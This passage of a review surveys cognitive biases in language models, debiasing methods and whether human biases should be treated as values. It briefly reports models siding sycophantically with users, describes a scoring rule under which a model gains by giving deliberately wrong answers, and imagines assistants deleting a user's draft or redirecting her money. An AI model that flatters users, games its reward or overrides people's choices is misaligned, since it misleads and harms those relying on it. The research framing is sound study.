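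Only anchoring and framing passed a stricter test that treated each of the five cases as one independent observation and corrected for testing six biases at once. Kraishan therefore calls framing reversed, but says the models only lean the opposite way on escalation, confirmation and loss aversion. Loss aversion has the largest average but also the widest interval, because how far the models leaned varied from case to case.

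Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have made models overcorrect for human biases. For loss aversion he offers a simpler explanation, that the models choose whatever has the higher expected value. If so, the two versions of the question would differ in a way that matters to a sensible chooser, although the test assumes they don't, and the negative score would not be a bias by the standard of expected value.

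The framing result is harder to explain, since Malberg's team found an average of +0.41 with the same kind of question. Kraishan points to three differences: his models are newer, he used only five cases per bias, and he averaged ten varied responses, whereas the earlier study took one.

The order of subtraction may also matter. Malberg's basic formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's does the reverse. Both then multiply by k, and Kraishan describes applying the benchmark's k values as specified. If Malberg's team chose those values for their own order of subtraction, a human-like shift would have a negative score in Kraishan's study. Anchoring could be unaffected, because Malberg's full formula can compare answers by their distance from a reference value such as an anchor.

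This is only a possibility, but anyone can check it because Kraishan has released his code and data. Until someone does, I would not treat the reversals as established. A sign error would not affect his findings about the size of the biases, which include most of what he reports on longer reasoning.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment and expect careful thought to reduce them. Researchers can test this idea directly on models trained to reason. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a version that did not reason, and also capped the reasoning at 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

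The reasoning models were no less biased. Their scores, ignoring sign, were 0.031 larger on average (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), so the true difference may well be zero. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the scores in any model. Asking the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring in all five cases, but only by 0.015 on average, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

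The limits had little effect on how much the models reasoned. The table gives the average number of tokens each model actually used.

| Model | Thinking off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

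For GPT-5.1, the experiment compares no reasoning with about a hundred words of it. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, it compares long reasoning with slightly longer reasoning, and the versions without reasoning are separate models that differ in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best evidence because the experiment tested the same model with no reasoning and with several hundred tokens of it. Its bias barely changed. These results don't show what ten or a hundred times as much reasoning would do.

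Price negotiations gave a more favourable result. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested negotiations in which one model sold a product to another. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above the seller's target. They scored each deal for the buyer from 0, the highest price they assumed the buyer would accept, to 1, the buyer's target price.

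In one negotiation over a flat, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. The researchers' rule put the buyer's highest acceptable price at $2,244, so the buyer's score was (2,244 − price) / 714. The seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o, as the buyer, agreed to $2,400, a score of −0.22. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 held out for $1,950, a score of 0.41.

The next table gives the average drop in the buyer's score when the seller opened high, compared with ordinary negotiations. A smaller drop means less anchoring.

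| Buyer | Buyer not told of the tactic | Buyer told of the tactic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that long reasoning reduces anchoring, but for o1 this held only with a warning about the tactic. With the warning, o1 resisted the high opening price better than GPT-4o. QwQ resisted it better than Qwen2.5, the model it is built on, with or without a warning.

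A few differences could reconcile the two studies. Takenami's team set o1 to its highest reasoning effort, and a negotiation takes many turns, so the buyer has several chances to think again. The buyer also has a clear goal, a low price, and can reason about the seller's strategy. A manager who has to pick a budget share has no correct answer against which extra reasoning could check the choice. QwQ also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training as well as in how long it reasons, so its advantage may not come from the reasoning itself.

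Results on tasks with a definite answer support the same explanation. When models worked step by step, the believability of a conclusion had much less influence on whether they judged an argument logically valid, which they can check one step at a time. Knipper and colleagues also found reasoning models less prone to framing, as in the surgeons example, which takes one subtraction to solve. Qwen2.5-32B resisted framing 60% of the time and QwQ-32B 82%. The researchers report no comparable gain on other biases, although resistance to representativeness rose almost as much with QwQ-32B, from 40% to 59%.

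If Claude Haiku 4.5 anchored because it stopped reasoning too early, more reasoning should have reduced the anchoring, but it did not. The model may instead have learned the pattern from text, or it may take a number in a question as a hint about the right answer.

### Why the studies disagree

All four large models in Bini's study scored perfectly on the Linda problem, perhaps because they had memorised the solution. The original anchoring question about African countries in the United Nations has a similar weakness, since a model that can recall the figure does not need to estimate it. Knipper's and Malberg's teams avoided this problem by writing new cases.

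Many studies also use very few questions. Bini and colleagues asked each question 100 times, but 100 answers to one question show only how a model handles that question. Three of their questions tested whether someone realises that small samples vary more than large ones. For example, a small hospital has more days than a large one on which over 60% of newborns are boys. GPT-4 always answered two of the three questions rationally and made the human error on the third every time. A researcher who used only one of these questions could have concluded that GPT-4 always neglects sample size or that it never does, depending on which one they used.

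The amount of detail in a scenario also affects how much bias models show. Knipper and colleagues wrote each scenario at five levels of detail. Between the least detailed version and the fourth level, resistance to availability bias rose from 72% to 87%, while resistance to overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, fell from 67% to 55%. More detail can help a model identify the relevant information, but it can also emphasise the misleading part of the question.

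The models also differ in training and age. Newer studies usually change the questions and scoring along with the models, so comparing an old result with a new one cannot show how much of the change came from the models. Running the same new questions on several generations of models would be more informative than another survey of the latest systems.

### When a shift is not a mistake

Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a bias. In *Cognitive Bias in Large Language Models* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that many of the biases reported in models may not be genuine, but that some are, and that developers should work to reduce those. A change of wording sometimes carries information, in which case a model that responds to it is not making a mistake.

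One of Knipper's scenarios asks who is more likely to be a photographer, Benjamin, who wears a baggy designer shirt and has tattoos, or James, who is dressed formally. Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, after noting that clothing has no definitive link to profession. The researchers counted this as representativeness bias because the unbiased answer was "It could be either". But if 3% of people who dress like Benjamin are photographers and only 1% of those who dress like James are, Benjamin is more likely to be one. No such figures could justify the wrong answer to the Linda problem, because two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is on its own.

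Another example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The researchers treat the sure option as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But under expected utility theory, taking the sure option can be rational, since someone who owns only 50 coins could reasonably refuse a 20% chance of losing everything.

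Anchors can also be informative, as Lieder pointed out. A high opening price, for example, may be a sign that the seller will not go very low, so a buyer who then pays more has not necessarily made an error. In that case, Takenami's measure mixes anchoring with ordinary bargaining.

Other results are difficult to excuse. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their choice between two versions of a problem with identical final payoffs, even though both versions were in the same prompt. A patient who picks a surgeon with an 83% success rate over one with an 11% mortality rate, whether on her own or on a model's advice, gets worse odds by her own standard. Thorstad wrote before these tests, but they seem to support both parts of his view.

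### The evidence by bias

In the table, "strong" means different kinds of test give the same result, and "weak" means the result depends on very few questions or on a doubtful score.

| Bias | Human pattern | Model pattern | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anchoring** | Estimates move towards a number just seen | Same direction in most models, old and new | Strong, but mixed on whether reasoning reduces it |
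| **Belief bias** | Believable conclusions make arguments seem valid | Same direction in most models, and much weaker with step-by-step working | Strong |
| **Gains and losses** | People take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss | Same in three of four large models from 2023 and 2024 | Moderate, from one famous pair of questions |
| **Ambiguity aversion** | People prefer known odds to unknown odds | Same in all four of those models | Weak, from one question |
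| **Omission bias** | Harm from acting seems worse than equal harm from inaction | Stronger than in people in several chatbots | Moderate |
| **Framing** | Choices change with the description | Human direction in Malberg's tests, opposite in Kraishan's | Strong that wording matters, conflicting on direction |
| **Loss aversion** | Losses count for more than equal gains | From none to strong in Malberg's tests, opposite lean in Kraishan's | Conflicting |
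| **Overconfidence** | Confidence exceeds accuracy | Present in Llama 3 70B, absent in Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Bini's two questions | Weak, and dependent on the model |
| **Optimism** | People overestimate the chance of success | Most models score as optimistic, but the score also picks up inconsistent probabilities | Weak |
| **Conjunction fallacy** | A detailed description seems more probable than a general one | Absent in large models on the Linda problem | Weak, because models may remember the solution |
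| **Sample size neglect** | People trust small samples too much | Mostly absent in large models, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each failed one of three questions | Moderate |
| **Availability** | Easily recalled examples seem more common | Small or absent in newer models | Moderate |
| **Confirmation bias** | People favour evidence for what they already believe | Rare in Knipper's tests, opposite lean in Kraishan's | Moderate that it is weak, weak that it reverses |
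| **Escalation of commitment** | People keep investing in failing projects | Slight lean the opposite way in Kraishan's tests | Weak |
| **Status quo bias** | People prefer to leave things as they are | Reversed on average in Malberg's 20 models | Moderate, from one benchmark |

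## Ways to build a system without a given bias

Developers can try to reduce a bias during training by changing the rewards or how they handle human ratings. After training, they can change the model's internal activity or the question it receives. Each approach has reduced some bias in experiments, mostly on questions with a known right answer, but several attempts created a new error or damaged other abilities.

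### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning training rewards a model based only on whether its answer is correct, which discourages biases that lead to wrong answers. It does not discourage overconfidence, because a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether the model presents it as a guess or as a certainty.

A scoring rule can correct this. It is a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened, and a common choice is the squared-error rule, or Brier score:

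penalty = (q − outcome)²

Here q is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports q, her expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when q is 0.7, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The table compares this rule with one that penalises the absolute difference between q and the outcome.

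| Reported chance of rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without squaring, she would do best by claiming to be certain. A rule can therefore penalise every error and still encourage overconfidence.

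Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q with each answer and gave it

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports exactly p, the expected reward is p². An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average and one that is 30% likely earns 0.09, so the model still gains by choosing the likelier answer.

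Some other scoring rules would spoil this. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would score 0.

Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The team removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

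| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks, training with the ordinary reward made the model's calibration worse, while training with the new one roughly halved its calibration error. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of rewards and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

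### Training on correct forecasts

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the answers it should give. Gao, Jiang and Yan did this for extrapolation bias, the habit of expecting recent trends to continue, in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026). They gave Qwen3-32B artificial series of numbers and chose how much of each movement would carry over to the next period, so they could calculate the best forecast.

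The untrained model overreacted much as people do. In series with no carry-over from one value to the next, for every 10 points the model raised a forecast, the outcome was about 4.6 points below that forecast. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference, and a paragraph warning it about extrapolation only reduced the shortfall to 4.4 points. Gao and colleagues then trained it on about 30,000 examples, each paired with the best forecast, which cost a few hundred dollars. On new series of the same kind, the shortfall fell to 0.7 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

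### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Many questions have no answer key, so developers rely on raters, and a reward model treats the raters' shared mistakes as signs of quality. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct this through β, the number in the preference formula that sets how closely choices follow rewards. Developers usually use one value of β for all comparisons. Horter's team calculates a separate value for each:

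β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Another language model, acting as a judge, estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a rating with a D of 0.2 had a β above 0.99, and one with a D of 0.6 had a β below 0.01. With these settings, the method comes close to discarding ratings that look biased.

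The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. If a statistician solves the Linda problem correctly, her rating is valuable even though the question invites a mistake. In a small test with 21 questions, using only the judge's assessment of the question produced 9.4% correct answers, about the same as ordinary training (9.9%), while using its assessment of the chosen answer produced 54.6%.

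For the main experiment, Horter's team took the questions on 29 biases from Malberg's benchmark and turned each into a choice between an unbiased answer and a typically biased one. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train Mistral-7B, which had chosen correctly 42.4% of the time before any tuning.

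| Share of ratings favouring the biased answer | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after training with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three quarters of the ratings were biased, ordinary training produced a model that almost never chose correctly. With the judge, the model chose correctly 67.6% of the time, a modest result given that random guessing between two options would score 50%. With Qwen3-8B, the method raised correct choices from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant.

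The benefit depended on whether the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method beat ordinary training by over 80 points. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The method still needs a small set of examples with known answers, because the researchers first used 20 for each bias to check the judge and reversed its scores where they consistently pointed the wrong way.

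The method is easier to test with simulated raters than it would be to use in practice. Every wrong rating in the experiment reflected a known bias on a question with a known answer, and developers who have such answers could train on them directly. The method would be most useful for questions without known answers, but on those questions a judge that shares the raters' bias could approve their mistakes without anyone noticing. Horter and colleagues expect that a model can recognise a bias more easily than it can avoid it, because training text describes biases. That is plausible for famous biases but less so for obscure ones.

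### Changing a model's internal activity

Activation steering changes how a trained model processes a question, without retraining it. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial systems. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

They wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one encouraged trust in a heuristic and the other warned against it. The average difference in the model's activity between the two gave a direction v. While the model answered questions, they subtracted a multiple of v from its activity at one layer:

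new activity = old activity − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Huang's team applied the method to four groups of biases and measured the share of biased answers. They also ran 25 tests of general ability.

| Group of biases | Example | Fall in biased answers, average of both models | Change in Qwen's ability, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment | Anchoring | 27.9% | −19.0 |
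| Information processing | Preferring a text because of its position | 28.4% | −10.8 |
| Social | Relying on a stereotype | 29.7% | −0.3 |
| Response | Choosing the first survey option | 26.0% | −1.1 |

Llama lost less than one point of ability on average. Qwen needed much stronger steering for the two groups that include most classic cognitive biases, which probably explains the damage to its ability.

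The researchers probably had not isolated the biases. The learned directions did only 1.6% better than random directions at reducing biased answers, and a direction learned from one group worked about equally well on the others. Disturbing a model's activity in almost any direction may make it respond less to the misleading part of a question, and sometimes to the useful parts too. The researchers also tried 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model and reported the best trade-offs, which may make the reductions look larger than they would be on new questions.

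*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence for directions specific to each bias. A direction learned from one bias had some effect on others but always worked best on the bias it was learned from. Even so, the reduction in bias was modest, and correct answers also fell somewhat.

### Warnings and repeated estimates

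Telling a model to avoid a bias is easy but unreliable. In Huang's tests, such instructions raised a measure of independence from the order of survey options by 40.5 points but lowered accuracy on judgment questions by 4.4 points. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found similarly mixed results in two older models. A warning cut the share of comparisons in which GPT-3.5 followed a supposed majority opinion from 52% to 26%, but warnings about option order had little effect. When asked to answer as most people would, GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority in 96% of comparisons.

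More detailed guidance can make a model's answers less rational than no guidance. Bini and colleagues gave models a four-step procedure for rational choice, which did not reduce bias on three questions about risky choices. When they instead gave the models the main findings of prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to handle. The description of how people choose may also have led the models to imitate those choices.

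Another method is to ask a model for several estimates and average them, which can improve one person's guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates, each with a weight. For example, when asked directly for the chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, a model answered 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

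Only 11 of the 45 tests planned in advance confirmed a shift, and some of those were about a bias itself rather than the five-estimate format. The format's effect also varied in direction between models. In one task, the models were told that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The format also appeared to reduce anchoring on random numbers in Qwen3-8B and increase it in gpt-oss-120b, although Jhang had not planned formal tests of those two changes.

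A shared error in the five estimates would explain this, since averaging cannot remove such an error and numbers written in one reply are far from independent. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed those measures by less than 0.1 points, so the added error came from asking for weights rather than from applying them.

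Asking for related probabilities together worked better. Four of the six model configurations gave more consistent answers when they estimated the probabilities of a single event and a combination of events in one reply. The improvement was 2.3 to 3.4 points, less than the 5 points Jhang had set as the smallest difference of interest.

### Reordering, rewording and hiding facts

Developers can also remove the cause of a bias from the question. If a model favors the first option, they can ask twice, reversing the order the second time. If the model prefers essay A 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 50%, and neither essay benefits from its position. The judge in Horter's main experiment compared answers in both orders for this reason. With two options, this doubles the number of calls, and longer lists need more.

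Neutral rewording works similarly. Before the model sees the two surgeons' records, a program could convert the 11% mortality rate into an 89% survival rate, so that both records use the same measure. The program could also delete an irrelevant number that might act as an anchor.

The original wording has to be removed from the model's input, because models are bad at ignoring text they have been given. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared models' decisions about people with the decisions of a copy that had not been given their race or gender. The tests concern social prejudice, but the technique applies equally to cognitive bias. Asking a model to decide as if it had not been given this information moved its answers further from the copy's. The average distance, in log-odds, rose from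 1.3 to 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.9 to 9.2 for GPT-4.1. Placing a version without race or gender in the same conversation did not solve the problem either.

They then tested sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up. Every prompt contained both accounts, and only their order and which one was labelled "my side" or "their side" changed. Qwen's log-odds of supporting a position were 16.1 higher when the user held it than when the other person did, and GPT-4.1's were 9.3 higher. An increase of 2.3 in log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

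For the blinded version, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. The original model then received the copy's verdict and gave its own. Qwen adopted the copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, which greatly reduced sycophancy. But both models adopted the verdict more often when it favoured the user, so some sycophancy remained. A system that returned the copy's verdict directly would avoid this.

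Blinding takes an extra call and makes the user wait longer. It also requires someone to know which facts are irrelevant. In the disputes, the models rarely called a blinded copy for a verdict, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. For some biases, even a person may not know what to hide, since an anchor such as a seller's opening price can be informative.

### How debiasing fails

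Debiasing can overshoot and produce the opposite bias. When Christian and Mazor told the models not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 went from leaning 9.3 towards the user to leaning 5.9 against. The same instruction left Qwen's lean above 11. An instruction pushes a model in one direction without specifying how far, and steering has the same problem if developers choose the wrong strength. A scoring rule avoids this in principle, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects a larger penalty for reporting any higher or lower number.

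Christian and Mazor also found that GPT-4.1 sided against the user in a minority of disputes before it was given any instruction, so shifting every judgment away from the user would make those cases worse.

A change of sign can be a reasonable correction rather than overshoot. Gao and colleagues also trained their model on real monthly share returns. Before training, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points. Shares with high recent returns tend to fall back slightly, so a negative effect is reasonable. Whether 0.12 is too much depends on how strongly returns reverse.

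Success on a test may also fail to carry over to new material. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with the squared-error rule cut calibration error from 42.0% to 15.7% on the task used for training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was 33.3%, compared with 32.2% for the untrained model. The model may have learned how often it is right on the training task instead of how to judge each answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If it still reports 60% on easier questions that it gets right 90% of the time, its error is 30 points.

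This failure is avoidable in at least some cases. Another method in the same paper, which trained the model towards targets based on entropy (a measure of uncertainty), had an error of only 3.2% on GSM8K. Horter's team also found some transfer. Training on a small set of questions about eight biases raised their model's accuracy on anchoring questions in Malberg's benchmark from 37.7% to 44.3%.

The third danger is damage to other abilities, as when Qwen lost 19 points to steering. Damani and colleagues saw this on a smaller scale when they used 500 worked examples to prepare a model for calibration training. It became the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. The corrected behaviour can also contain a new error, which a test for the original bias alone would miss. Training raised the average monthly return forecast by Gao's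 model from 1.1%, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, although the median forecast did not change.

### Which biases look avoidable

Developers have the most success removing a bias when there is an agreed standard and a checkable answer. Overconfidence on factual questions meets both conditions, as do errors in probability problems that state all the necessary numbers. Training can then reward the right answer, which penalizes overcorrection as much as undercorrection. Developers still have to check that the improvement extends beyond the training tasks.

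| Standard | What developers can check | Examples | Most promising method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed | The answer itself | Overconfidence on factual questions, neglect of stated base rates, belief bias in logic | Training on correct answers, with a scoring rule for confidence |
| Agreed | Whether the answer changes when an irrelevant detail changes | Anchoring on a random number, preference for the first option, siding with the user in a dispute | Removing the detail, or averaging over versions |
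| Disputed | Only agreement with a chosen standard | Omission bias, loss aversion | None until developers choose a standard |

For the biases in the middle row, consistency is a weaker target than correctness because a model can be consistently wrong. Developers therefore need a separate test of whether its answers are good. For omission bias and loss aversion, they would first have to decide whose standard to judge the answers by.

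## When a human bias may be part of what people value

Before developers remove loss aversion from a system, they have to decide whether it is a mistake. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant handle small financial decisions for her, and someone offers her a bet with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. Its average gain is

½ × 100 − ½ × 50 = 25

Left to herself, she would decline. If a loss counts 2.25 times as much to her as an equal gain, the bet is worth

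½ × 100 − ½ × 2.25 × 50 = −6.25

The figure of 2.25 is the median from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money gambles, according to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper about training language models. People vary around the median, and anyone with a weight below 2 would take this bet. The assistant could accept the bet, decline it, or explain the numbers and let her choose.

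### Mistake, preference or considered judgment

One view is that the extra weight is an error, so the assistant should accept the bet. Ordinary caution about money cannot explain her refusal unless she is very poor. If she valued every doubling of her wealth equally, for example, she would decline only if she owned less than 100. If she turns down 100 such bets one at a time, she also gives up an average gain of 2,500, although the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. She would probably accept all 100 if someone offered them together.

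Another view is that the extra weight she gives to losses is a preference, so the assistant should decline the bet. Losing 50 may upset her more than winning 100 would please her, and that feeling is a real consequence of the bet. This defence depends partly on whether she is right about how bad a loss will feel, and people can be wrong about that. If she expects to brood for a week but would forget by dinner, the assistant could correct that belief.

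As a compromise, the assistant could ask what she would endorse on reflection. It would show her both calculations and the package of 100 bets, then follow her decision. But her answer may depend on how it explains them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices. Some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one answer. The paper also cites evidence that the order of questions changes the values people report. An assistant that leads with the average gain of 25 may therefore get a different "considered" answer from one that leads with the even chance of losing 50.

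### Impatience, inaction and family

Each view does better on some biases than on others. Suppose an impatient woman plans to wait until day 31 for 110 rather than take 100 on day 30, but asks for the 100 when day 30 comes. An assistant told to respect her preference would have to choose between two conflicting ones. The error view is more persuasive here, and she may share it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, distinguish naive planners, who expect their future preferences to match their present ones, from sophisticated planners, who foresee the temptation and arrange to avoid it. If she tells the assistant in advance to ignore her on day 30, it has her authority to hold her to the plan. Even then, she might have a good new reason to want the money early, such as a broken boiler.

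Omission bias is a harder case. Suppose a vaccine would kill 5 children in 10,000 but prevent a disease that would kill 10, and a father refuses it for his child because he could not bear to cause the child's death. If only outcomes matter, he is making a mistake. But some people believe, after long reflection, that killing is worse than letting die, so asking him to reflect may not change his mind. Respecting his preference is also harder to justify than in the case of the bet, because his child bears the risk.

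Partiality to one's own family counts as a bias only if the standard is equal concern for everyone. By that standard, a mother is wrong to pay for her daughter's music lessons if the money would do more good for a stranger's child. Most parents would reject the standard rather than change their behaviour, and an assistant that redirected the money without telling her would be acting on somebody else's values. The same mother might agree that she should not favour her daughter when marking exams, so whether she endorses a bias can depend on her role as well as on the bias itself.

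The reflective view works best in these cases, but it is also the hardest to apply. A system would have to infer what people would conclude under good conditions, but it can usually observe only what they do.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour would not reveal what she wants. Their argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from her actions.

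1. Divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R).
2. Suppose a system already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Watching her for longer can teach it nothing more.
3. Choose any reward function at all. Some planner combines with it to produce exactly her behaviour, if only a planner that ignores the reward and always does what she does. Her behaviour therefore rules out no goal.
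4. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that she wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. Another is that she wants to do precisely whatever she does, and so never makes a mistake.
5. Reversing both parts also leaves her behaviour unchanged. If she pursues R well, then someone who wants the exact opposite of R and always picks the worst option behaves identically. This description is about as simple as the true one.

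The bet gives a small example. All of these people decline it.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| As much money as possible | Gives losses too much weight by mistake |
| To avoid losses, which matter 2.25 times as much to her as gains | Without error |
| As much money as possible | Believes her chance of winning is below one in three |
| The reverse of the second person's aims, so the bet is worth +6.25 to her | Always picks the worse option |
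| Nothing in particular | Declines bets out of habit |

Other choices could identify the third person, for instance if her bets on other things revealed her estimate of the odds. But if one of the first two always chooses by mistake what the other's values would require, no further behaviour can tell them apart.

The last, less certain part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones. They reason that it has to include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversal in step 5 does not depend on this conjecture.

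People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system needs such assumptions too, and it cannot get them from observation alone.

Examining a person's internal reasoning might help separate their values from their biases. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win it, or she may want him to win and think from his confidence that he will. An observer could tell which by following the steps of her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step was about.

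### Learning from biased choices

Shah and colleagues accepted this result and asked how few assumptions would be enough. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that wrongly attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so she could enjoy writing it again.

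The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program is given her goals on some tasks or that her choices are close to the best possible. They then simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and some also chose partly at random. A program used their moves to infer what each square was worth to them, then planned a route. The table shows how much of the best possible reward its routes earned, averaged over all types of simulated people.

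| What the program assumed about how people choose | Share of the best possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| They choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| They make random errors but have no bias | 79.7% |
| Learned from data, with goals known on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned from data, starting from near-perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned from data, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than either of the usual fixed assumptions. The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The method performed worse than an exact calculation because a neural network learns to plan only approximately. For people who chose perfectly, the approach with some known goals earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for the exact calculation.

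For the woman offered the bet, though, the program's conclusion would depend mostly on the added assumptions. If it assumes that her choices are nearly perfect, it will tend to treat her dislike of losses as a preference, since declining is then the right choice. If it learns from tasks with known goals, such as scoring points in a game, it may find that she avoids losses there too and treat her dislike of losses as an error everywhere. She could still have good reasons to treat her savings differently from points in a game.

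*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that biased choices can sometimes reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect ones. In its driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whether or not she liked speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally. A program had to identify which of four sets of preferences a driver had. It typically gave the true set a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing, after observing the driver with the longest planning horizon, and about 50% after observing the one with the shortest.

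This works only if the program has the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it treat biased people as if their errors were random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing the exact strength. In the random test environments, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which choices were more informative than perfectly rational ones.

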